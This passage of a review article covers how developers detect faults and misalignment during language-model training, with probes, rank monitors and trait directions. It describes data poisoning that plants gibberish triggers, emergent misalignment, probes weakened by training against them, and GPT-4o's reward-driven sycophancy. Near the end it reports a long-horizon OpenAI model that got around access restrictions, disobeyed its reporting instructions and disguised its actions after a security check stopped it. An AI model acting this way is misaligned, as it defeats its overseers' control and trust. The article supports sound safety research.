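To test whether this head matters, Dahiya and Blondin copied its weights from the finished model into the checkpoint at update 2,000 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7 percent, and the average logit gap moved from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35 percent of the way to its final value of 3.79. So the missing head accounts for a good part of the dip, but other components must also have changed.

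The researchers changed the model and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. However, this result would not have helped a developer at update 2,000 predict the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin found the suppressing head in the finished model and traced it back through training. The model has 144 heads, and at the low point this one looked much like the others. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, different heads did the suppressing.

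Accuracy dips during training on some tasks but not on others. In a test where the model had to recall one of two facts it had just read, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at update 512 to 8.3 percent at update 3,000, then ended at 91.7 percent. Dahiya and Blondin found no such dip in a test of matching verbs to their subjects. A developer would need to track many tasks to know which ones are getting worse at any point.

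### The order in which skills appear

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks 91 small tasks across about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models. The models come from four families and have between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Of the tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The paper counts a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80 percent.

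The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, then changes between capital and small letters, then word forms, then translation and finally the harder tasks. For each of the 45 pairs of models, the team calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learned the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.64. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned a chained task no earlier than its parts.

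The agreement depends on the definition of learning. When the team instead counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model reached 80 percent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach 80 percent of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but a fixed threshold puts all the tasks a model never learns into one group at the end of the ranking, so models may agree partly because they fail at the same hard tasks.

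Up to this point, the team had used only outputs. They then looked for the same structure in the activations. For each task, they averaged the activations at the last token before the answer, over prompts that the model answered correctly. To forecast how accuracy on a chained task *c* would develop, they combined the accuracy curves of the other tasks:

$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(t)$$

Here *a* is the accuracy on task *j* at time *t*. The weights *w* depend on how similar the tasks' activations are and stay fixed during training. The forecasts for 26 chained tasks had an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

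The prediction uses the measured accuracy of dozens of other tasks as well as the model's internals. It also requires prompts that the model already answers correctly, so, as described, it cannot forecast an ability that has yet to appear. The R² is a squared correlation, which measures whether two curves have the same shape but ignores differences in height. If a model's accuracy rises from 0 to 80 percent and the forecast rises from 0 to 40 percent with the same shape, R² is a perfect 1. Nearly all tasks improve during training, so even a crude forecast will often correlate with the measured accuracy.

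The average error is more informative than R². It ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points across nine models, and rose to between 19 and 32 points when the team made the forecasts from simple tasks only. For the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, the average error rose from 10 to 24 points even though R² improved from 0.84 to 0.86.

Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest using their tasks to monitor whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. This is plausible because models learn the tasks in a consistent order, and a developer could do it using only the model's outputs. The activations seem more useful for studying why some tasks develop together.

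### How many dimensions the activations use

Other researchers summarize the whole set of activations instead of following one task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, ran 15,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token. They calculated how the variation among these lists of numbers is spread over different directions. If a share *p* of the variation lies along each direction *i*, the effective rank is

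$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 97 percent and the other three for 1 percent each, it is about 1.2.

In the Pythia and OLMo 2 models, the loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank first dropped, then grew to two or three times its size, and then shrank again. As the rank grew, the Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data more closely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly while the rank was shrinking. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both periods.

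Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. Many things change during pretraining, so a gain in TriviaQA that coincides with a falling rank may have another cause. Li and colleagues also saw the rank rise and then fall in a tiny model where some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. Those two conditions were enough, and nearly every language model meets them. The phases may therefore be a general result of training and not a reliable sign that a model has gained a particular ability.

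The effective rank is a single number calculated from thousands of texts, so it can miss changes just as the loss does. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variation, the accuracy of a 1-billion-weight Pythia model on SciQ fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, about the same as guessing. Removing the top directions had little effect. Much of what the model needs to answer these questions is in directions that contribute little to the variation, so the effective rank might barely move when those directions change.

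The measurements during post-training are closer to a practical use. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and fell during reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested the model on math competition problems, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than before with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. Its answers had apparently become more reliable but less varied, which the mean reward would not show. But the test with 256 attempts measures the loss of variety directly and needs no activations. The effective rank could at most serve as a first sign that takes less compute, and researchers would have to show that it falls in other runs where variety declines and not in runs where variety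 is maintained.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from activations

Saving computing time is also the reason to train probes that predict benchmark results. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) report that a full evaluation of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about an hour because the model has to write out long answers. Their probe took about three minutes because it uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether the answer would be right.

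The probe's training targets come from having a checkpoint answer each practice question several times, eight in the case of pretraining checkpoints. If five of the eight answers are correct, the target for that question is 5/8. The probe learns to predict this number from the checkpoint's activations. The probe is a small Transformer, much larger than a linear probe, and each of its layers receives the activations from one layer of the model.

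The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one pretraining checkpoint, the Transformer probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark for which the team had only 64 test questions. A linear probe averaged 0.58, the same as a prediction based on loss.

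So the activations contain usable information about success, but a simple probe didn't detect it. As with any probe, the larger one's predictions could depend partly on something else, such as question length. Comparing it with an equally large network given only the questions would show how much the activations contribute.

A probe that tracks progress also needs an average prediction that moves with the model's true score, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of the questions at one checkpoint and 50 percent at the next. A probe could rank the questions correctly at both checkpoints while its average prediction stayed at 40 percent, and a developer relying on it would miss the improvement.

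Liu, Lun and colleagues report that probes trained on an earlier checkpoint still work on later ones. Reusing a probe saves time, because training a new one requires running the slow evaluation it is meant to replace. But an old probe is most likely to fail when the activations change in a way that was absent from its training data, which is when a developer would most want a warning. Developers could use such probes between full evaluations, but would still need to run full evaluations occasionally to check the probes. For harmful traits, a developer may also have no reliable labels.

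### Patterns found after the fact

Most of these studies began with finished runs, and striking results are easier to find in hindsight. For a Pythia model with 144 attention heads and 154 checkpoints, taking one measurement per head at every checkpoint gives 22,176 values. If one value in 1,000 looks striking by chance, about 22 will look striking even if nothing important happened. Repeating the test on new runs helps, and Dahiya and Blondin did so on nine. To use an internal measure as an alarm, a developer would have to choose the measure and its threshold in advance, then count its misses and false alarms on other runs.

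The spacing of checkpoints also limits what researchers can say about timing. The suppressing head's attention to the repeated name rose from 1 to 85 percent between two consecutive Pythia checkpoints about 2 billion training tokens apart, so the change may have been sudden or fairly gradual. Model size is another limit. POLCA has worked on models with 9 million and 40 million weights, and the detailed explanation of the dip covers models of up to 1 billion. Current commercial models are far larger, and none of this evidence shows that the same measurements would be as easy to interpret in those larger models.

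*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, May 2026) describes a hidden transition in 63 base models from 16 families, a claim that needs particular caution. In smaller models, higher HellaSwag scores tended to go with lower scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In larger models, the two scores rose together. Across eight Pythia models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, and Amin puts the turning point for this family at 3.5 billion weights.

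The comparison uses finished models of different sizes, so it is not evidence that any model went through a transition during training. The main finding also comes from public benchmark scores and needs no internal measurement. The 95 percent interval for the turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion weights. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the Pythia data alone can't establish that the series contains a turning point.

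Between OLMo's 1-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1 percent. Amin presents this as independent confirmation, but OLMo can't independently test the predicted boundary because Amin also carried out this analysis and used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the boundary. The claim rests on one unreplicated paper and is best treated for now as a hypothesis about how two benchmarks relate across model sizes.

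## Experiments with planted faults and planted behaviours

Researchers can find out how often a measurement misses a problem or gives a false alarm by causing the problem deliberately. They train one copy of a model normally and another with a known fault in its software, hardware or data, and take the same measurements on both. Because they know which run has the fault and when it began, they can check whether each measurement departs from the normal run, and how soon.

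A planted fault may be cleaner or more severe than an accidental one. Some of the studies below therefore compare a run that had a real fault with a healthy run.

### What the loss curve catches

Engineers can easily see a loss that spikes or keeps rising. A loss that falls too slowly is harder to spot, because they first need to know how fast it ought to fall. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, take the expected curve from a smaller model. Working at Cerebras, a maker of AI processors, they divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted the result against the share of the run completed:

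$$\ell(\hat t)=\frac{L(\hat t\,T)}{L(T)}$$

Here *T* is the total number of updates and *t̂* runs from 0 to 1. Models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights then followed nearly the same curve. This requires the same number of training tokens per weight, the same learning-rate schedule, and an optimizer that averages its updates over the same share of the run.

Suppose a small model has a loss of 2.65 after 60 percent of its run and finishes at 2.50, a ratio of 1.06. A larger model expected to finish at 2.20 should then be at about 2.33 after 60 percent of its own run. If it is at 2.36, something may be wrong, even though its loss is still falling. The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so the team estimated it by choosing the value that best aligned the larger model's curve with the small model's between 25 and 50 percent of the run.

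The comparison exposed a real fault in a 1.8-billion-weight model that was to train on about 420 billion tokens. Even when smoothed, the model's loss did not visibly rise until after 90 percent of the run, but it had begun to depart from the curve of a 500-million-weight model at about 60 percent, some 126 billion tokens earlier. This earlier onset ruled out the team's obvious explanation, repeated text late in the training data, and suggested a link to a restart of the job on a new allocation of machines. By trying different batch sizes, the engineers traced the fault to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. They fixed the error and resumed training from a point before the curves separated, and the run then followed the reference curve.

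The smaller model needs only about 8 percent as much computing, since it has fewer weights and trains on proportionally fewer tokens. But a larger model can depart from the smaller one's curve without a fault. In some larger models of the same family, the training loss left the common curve late in the run because the models were improving more on their training text than on held-out text. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which introduced the idea on small models, found that poorly scaled settings also stop the curves from matching, even if they make the models only slightly worse.

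### A fault that builds up in the weight updates

Some faults grow for thousands of updates while the loss still looks normal. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, planted one in FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention that saves memory by never storing the full table of attention scores. Developers often run it with fewer digits per number to save time. Qiu and Yao had earlier found that the resulting rounding errors can be biased and push the weights in a few recurring directions.

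Errors of this kind add up differently from random ones. If *e* is the rounding error for one sample and *R* the direction in which it pushes the weights, the total over *n* samples is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_jR_j = nM + O_p(\sqrt n)$$

where *M* is the average push and the last term is random noise. After 10,000 samples the consistent part is 10,000 times as large as after one, while the noise has grown only about 100-fold. Over many updates, then, an increasing share of the weight change should lie along the few directions in *M*.

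Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token. In the faulty runs they cut two quantities in the backward pass, the part of the computation that produces the gradient, down to two, one or zero fraction bits. The monitor works as follows:

1. Subtract the attention weights of 500 updates ago from the current ones.
2. Compute the singular values of the difference, which measure how far the weights moved along each of a set of perpendicular directions.
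3. Calculate the effective rank from the squares of these values, with the same formula that Li, Agrawal and colleagues applied to activations. A low value means that most of the movement lay along a few directions.
4. Compare the result with the clean run at the same update.

The comparison matters because updates in a healthy run can also have a low rank. The team calculated a second measure, the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. At update 15,000, the run with zero fraction bits compared with the clean run like this:

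| Measurement | Share of the clean run's value |
|---|---|
| Stable rank of the recent weight change | 51% |
| Effective rank of the recent weight change | 87% |
| Size of the recent weight change | 104% |
| Stable rank of the weights themselves | 96% |
| Effective rank of the weights themselves | 97% |

At that point the loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag was still improving. The loss started rising about 4,000 updates later, at around update 19,000. The weights themselves were a poor guide because they still consisted largely of their random starting values. Subtracting an earlier copy of the weights removes those values.

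The team then made the monitor more sensitive. An attention head uses two weight matrices, called query and key, to determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and only their product affects the result. Small changes in each matrix can cancel or reinforce each other in the product. To a first approximation, the product changes by

$$\Delta F_{\text{lin}} = \Delta W_q W_k^{\top} + W_q\,\Delta W_k^{\top}$$

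With one fraction bit, the effective rank of the separate weight changes was 16.6 percent below the clean run at update 35,000, and that of the product's change was 25.8 percent below. The loss began to rise about 1,000 updates later. With two bits, the mildest fault, the gaps were 3.5 and 9.9 percent, and Huang and colleagues mark no upturn in the loss. These smaller gaps may have been an early warning of later trouble, or they may have been harmless.

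A second monitor helps engineers tell which part of the model to examine. Each layer has 128 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. The monitor measures the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is 4.85 if all experts are equally likely and falls toward zero if one gets nearly all the probability. At update 15,000 of the run with the attention fault, this entropy was within 0.6 percent of the clean run's, while the attention monitor's reading, the effective rank of the product's change, was about 13 percent lower. When the team changed a setting that balances the load between experts, the router's entropy moved by about 16 percent and the attention monitor's reading by less than 2 percent.

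The lead time of 4,000 updates is uncertain. In the first version of *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026), the effective rank collapsed between updates 10,000 and 14,000 and the loss diverged at about 22,000, a lead of 8,000 to 12,000 updates. Both versions identify the onset from plotted curves, without a threshold chosen in advance, so they report no false-alarm rate. The monitor also needs a clean run for comparison. A company can't train a commercial model twice to get one, and nobody has yet shown that a smaller model's curve can be used instead, as it can for the loss.

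*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports a similar order of events in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning runs often use one program to generate the rollouts and another to compute the updates, and the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities. When the researchers planted a fault that distorted the weight given to individual tokens, this discrepancy grew noticeably while the gradient norm and the entropy of the model's predictions still looked normal. By the time training collapsed, all three were abnormal. Researchers can measure the discrepancy by comparing output probabilities, so an early warning does not always require reading activations or weights.

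### Hardware that silently miscalculates

A defective processor can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's report of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They used software that always performs operations in the same order, so two healthy machines would produce identical results to the last digit and any difference came from the hardware.

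On the worst machine, about 3 percent of the attention computation's output values were wrong, while three machines produced no errors in that test. To isolate the effect on a single update, the team reset each faulty machine's weights to the healthy machine's after every step. The largest error in the gradient was then 5.1 percent of the gradient's length.

The team next let the errors accumulate during pretraining. The loss curves were nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. One machine made no errors until update 450, and then its weights began to diverge too. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most machines, regardless of how often they miscalculated. This suggests that even a few errors are enough to make the weights diverge, and that ordinary training then increases the difference.

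A model can end up with different weights without being worse. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, the model scored 90.8 percent when trained on a healthy machine and between 89.8 and 90.8 percent on 14 of the 15 faulty ones. The models from the faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on up to about 6 percent of the questions. Changing the random order of the data on a healthy machine changed 6.7 percent of the answers. An alarm based on the distance between weights would have gone off for many models that were as good as the healthy machine's.

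On the remaining machine, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model answered every question wrong. Spikes in the middle of training on other machines did no lasting damage, because the model had time to recover. In this experiment the loss curve did not show the harmless corruption, and it showed the harmful case too late for further training to repair it. The pretraining runs had no spikes, but they were short and used one machine at a time, so the experiment can't rule out worse damage in a long run on thousands of processors.

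Two later studies look for ways to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) measured both the largest change in the loss after a fault and the change that remained at the end of training. Some faults with a large immediate effect faded, while others kept biasing later updates. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. They saw short spikes in the loss and gradient norm as well as lasting differences in the weights. Repeating the latest training step whenever their detector found a suspicious update largely prevented the damage. Ma and colleagues had tried adding checksums to the matrix multiplications, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest repeating part of each step's work on a spare machine and comparing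 the two gradients.

### Behavior that comes from the training data

A model can also learn something harmful when the hardware and software work correctly. The loss still falls, because the model gets better at predicting its training data, and there is no numerical fault for stability monitors to detect.

Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters by adding pretraining documents in which gibberish followed a rare phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models at every size produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

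If each of the 250 documents had 2,000 tokens, together they would make up about two millionths of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest models. Even if the loss on every token in these documents fell by 5 nats, the average loss would fall by only 0.00001 nats, a third of the effect of the drug-dosage skill in the earlier calculation. A benchmark without the phrase would not reveal the behavior either. The number of documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model, so their share of the data and their effect on the average loss shrink as developers train on more text.

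Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models only to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The models did this without a secret phrase to trigger it. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as teaching material. Later experiments got similar results by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

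The loss in such a run measures how well the model predicts the insecure code or bad advice, so it can fall steadily while the model's answers to other questions get worse. Many coding benchmarks would not show the change either, because they check whether a program gives the right output, not whether an attacker could exploit it. To find the side effect, a developer has to ask unrelated questions and read the answers.

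A tester may need many answers to detect misaligned behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment by Dickson with nine open models, where fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 to only 0.68 percent. At that rate, a tester needs about 440 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Collecting that many at every checkpoint would be expensive, which is one reason researchers have looked for the same change in activations.

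### Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as malice. To find the vector for a trait, they average the activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. By tracking how far the activations move along this vector during fine-tuning, they can monitor and predict changes in the trait. They also use the vectors to counteract these changes.

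Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended the idea to seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their procedure is as follows:

1. For each trait, write five instructions that tell the model to show it and five that tell it to do the opposite. Combine each with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 prompts of each kind.
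2. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction for that trait.
3. Every ten updates during fine-tuning, give the model 115 neutral prompts, average its activations and measure their position along each of the seven directions.
4. Subtract the position before fine-tuning. The result is seven numbers that describe how far the model has moved.
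5. Use a statistical model, fitted to earlier runs, to convert the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6 percent.

If each activation had only two numbers and the direction for harmlessness were (0.6, 0.8), an average activation of (1, 2) would be at position 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 along that direction. If fine-tuning moved the average to (1, 1.5), the position would fall to 1.8, a change of −0.4.

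The researchers fitted the conversion on 48 runs of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The training data were insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary math problems. They then tested it on 36 runs with three datasets left out of the fit. To find the true rate of misalignment, they had GPT-4o score the models' answers to the questions Betley and colleagues had used.

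Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 exceeded the 6 percent threshold. The monitor missed about four of these (1.8 percent) and gave a false alarm on about five of the others (2.0 percent). It outperformed monitors based on single numbers, such as one that combined the training loss with the overall size of the change in activations.

Part of the test was easy, however, because one of the three new datasets, number sequences with sinister associations, failed to make the models misaligned and hardly moved their activations. Its 12 runs supplied 156 checkpoints, probably well over half of the safe ones. The hard cases are runs in which harmless training moves the activations a long way, and Nghiem and colleagues found that this does happen. In two runs of one Llama model, the activations had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0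 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. The two runs did differ in the full set of seven numbers. In a separate test with matched harmless and harmful data, the seven numbers again distinguished the two kinds of run.

In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the point where misbehavior crossed the threshold. An alarm before the crossing counts as a false alarm in the other figures, and there were only about five of those. If both results come from the same version of the monitor, the alarm must have coincided with the crossing in at least 15 of the 20 runs, and at most five were early warnings. This fits the finding, summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument*, that the internal drift became significant at about the point in training when the misbehavior became measurable.

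The main advantage of this method is that it takes little compute, because the model only processes 115 prompts, without writing any answers, and no second model has to grade them. A developer could run it every ten updates and save the full behavioral test for checkpoints that trigger an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it for this use. They also warn that a new architecture, fine-tuning method, training length or starting model may require a new calibration. For example, when they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the movement along the main direction reached its full size within ten updates and no longer indicated how misaligned a model was.

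### A behavioral test with known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University proposes a way to calibrate behavioural tests for evaluators who can only query a model. He first compares two sets of answers from the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. He then fine-tunes models on medical advice, a known share of which is subtly harmful, to learn how small a change the test can detect. If the test detects no change, he reports how large a change it could have missed.

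The test measures whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. Each of the first two traits has 30 basic questions, each phrased in six ways. Kaplan treats the six versions as one statistical observation because their answers aren't independent. With this number of questions, the test reliably detected changes of a few percentage points. In a preliminary version covering seven traits, two traits clearly changed but the overall score stayed the same, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the changes.

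Kaplan also took internal readings of the same models with the public code of Nghiem and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, the readings and the behavior both shifted as the share of harmful advice grew. For Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the internal readings moved steadily, but the answers of a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice were indistinguishable from those of one trained on correct advice. Its behavior changed only at 90 percent. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning and asked the same models again, their answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

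A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, although that estimate is less certain. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was apparently not planning something harmful and then covering it up.

This is the best evidence in these studies for reading activations, since a model that had changed would have passed the usual behavioral test. It is also evidence against relying on activations alone. If a product always reasons before answering, its users may never encounter the change, and an alarm based on activations would overstate the immediate danger. Users will encounter the change if the operator shortens or disables the reasoning to save money. A developer can't determine which case applies from activations, but can by testing with reasoning both on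 and off, which doesn't require access to the weights. Both models are small, and the questions are recognizable as a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but couldn't rule it out.

### What probes can miss

A probe or trait direction measures only the property it was built to measure. Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits, and a harmful habit that involves none of them might leave all seven numbers unchanged. These methods can also miss a model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, because 115 neutral prompts without the phrase may produce ordinary activations.

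Even when researchers choose the right property, they may not be able to read it in every model. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to find tokens that a model predicts badly. Much of this information is already in the output, because a model that gives its top token a low probability is more likely to be wrong. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss on each token fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall size of its activations. Across 14 models, such controls removed 60.3 percent of the correlation on average. The remainder can still be useful. Without further training, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight confident errors that a check of the model's confidence had missed, but it had to flag a fifth of all cases to do so.

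Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer had a controlled correlation of only about 0.10, near the level of random probes, while six other Pythia configurations had between 0.21 and 0.38. The signal was present at early checkpoints in both a healthy and a failing configuration, but it later disappeared in the failing one, even though the model's perplexity kept improving. A developer who had validated the probe at an early checkpoint and then watched only the loss would not have known that the probe had stopped working.

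This result comes from a single independent researcher and concerns one narrow property. Other probes may still work on the same models. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models in which Carmichael found almost no usable signal, but it was also one of the four on which Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor. Developers therefore have to validate each probe on the model they want to monitor, and repeat the check as training continues.

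Rare problems create a further difficulty, even for an accurate probe. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 cases, of which 1 percent are bad, with a probe that detects 95 percent of the bad cases and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the good ones. Of the 100 bad cases, it detects 95. Of the 9,900 good cases, it flags 495. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 16\%$$

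Nghiem and colleagues report much lower error rates, but almost half of the checkpoints in their test were dangerous. About 213 of the 218 or so alarms were real. If only 1 percent of checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in three would be real. Such alarms may still be good enough for deciding where to test further. In the example with 10,000 cases, the developer would examine 590 closely instead of all of them, and would miss five bad ones. But the alarms would be a poor basis for stopping a run automatically.

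A probe also tends to become less useful when developers train a model to lower the probe's score, because the model can change its activations without changing its behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that continually refitting the probe helps. The researchers fine-tuned models that complied with harmful requests, using a probe's score as the training signal. With a fixed probe, the score fell but the models remained harmful. When the researchers refitted the probe on the model's current activations after each update, harmful answers became much less common. The models rarely refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

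After training, a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless text about as well as before. This supports the claim that the property remained readable, at least in the models the researchers tested, which had 7 to 14 billion weights. But they refitted the probes on the same labeled examples throughout, and a developer would have no such examples for a harmful habit that nobody has yet identified.

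## What developers' own training runs have shown

In the experiments with planted faults, researchers knew what had gone wrong and usually had a healthy run for comparison. Developers who describe their own runs seldom have either advantage. Their accounts typically cover one model, with no second copy trained without the suspected cause, and most appeared after a failure. A company that explains a failure also wants customers and regulators to believe that it has found the cause, and it chooses which figures to release.

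These accounts are useful because they involve large models, real users and the tests companies use to make decisions. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a model with good scores can have a serious fault. It doesn't show how often this happens, because developers rarely write about launches that went well and can't report faults they never noticed.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release.

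The offline evaluations, which cover areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good, though no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage. These users seemed to like the update. None of the company's expert testers, who talk with each candidate at length before a launch, explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

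OpenAI weighed an update's good metrics against testers' unfavorable impressions and decided to release it. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see from early use that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A week after the release, OpenAI said it had made the wrong decision.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to the reward. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favors the frank answer. If approval makes up 30 percent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.81 and the flattering one 0.83, so the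 mean reward rises as the model learns to flatter. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. It calls this an early assessment and reports no run in which it removed one change at a time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

A user trial with ten times as many people would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have estimated their approval more precisely, and approval had gone up. The testers noticed something that the ratings didn't measure. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. One case can't show how reliable such evidence is, because testers must sometimes feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless.

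### Harmful answers traced to training examples

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, examined the preference-tuning stage of Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute (Ai2). According to Ai2 (2026), this stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, some of which asked for dangerous instructions framed as fiction or a hypothetical. The researchers could test their explanation for this change because they had the training data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipe.

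Goodfire traced part of the change to individual training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred answers, so becoming more willing to help with harmful requests lowers the loss on these pairs. Part of the damage would therefore appear as an improvement on the loss curve.

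The method, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, estimates before a full training run which behaviors a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress, without needing a list of behaviors to look for. In one case, it found a group of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference tuning made Olmo more willing to write such stories. The habit is trivial, but nobody would have thought to test for it, and the earlier calculations showed that averages are worst at revealing changes that nobody has thought to measure separately.

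Ai2 and Goodfire both benefit from this finding, since Ai2 promotes open models and Goodfire sells tools for inspecting them. The causal evidence is still better than in the GPT-4o case because the researchers could change one component of the training, rerun it and compare the result with the official checkpoints. They also tested targeted changes meant to reduce the harmful compliance while keeping the general gains. They attribute only part of the increase to the examples they identified.

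### Failures that appear only in long tasks

A test can also miss a fault because the test is too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. The model then took unwanted actions that the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access.

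In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to report its results only in an internal chat channel. The task's public instructions told participants to post their results on a public site. The model followed the public instructions. It spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and posted its results. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again.

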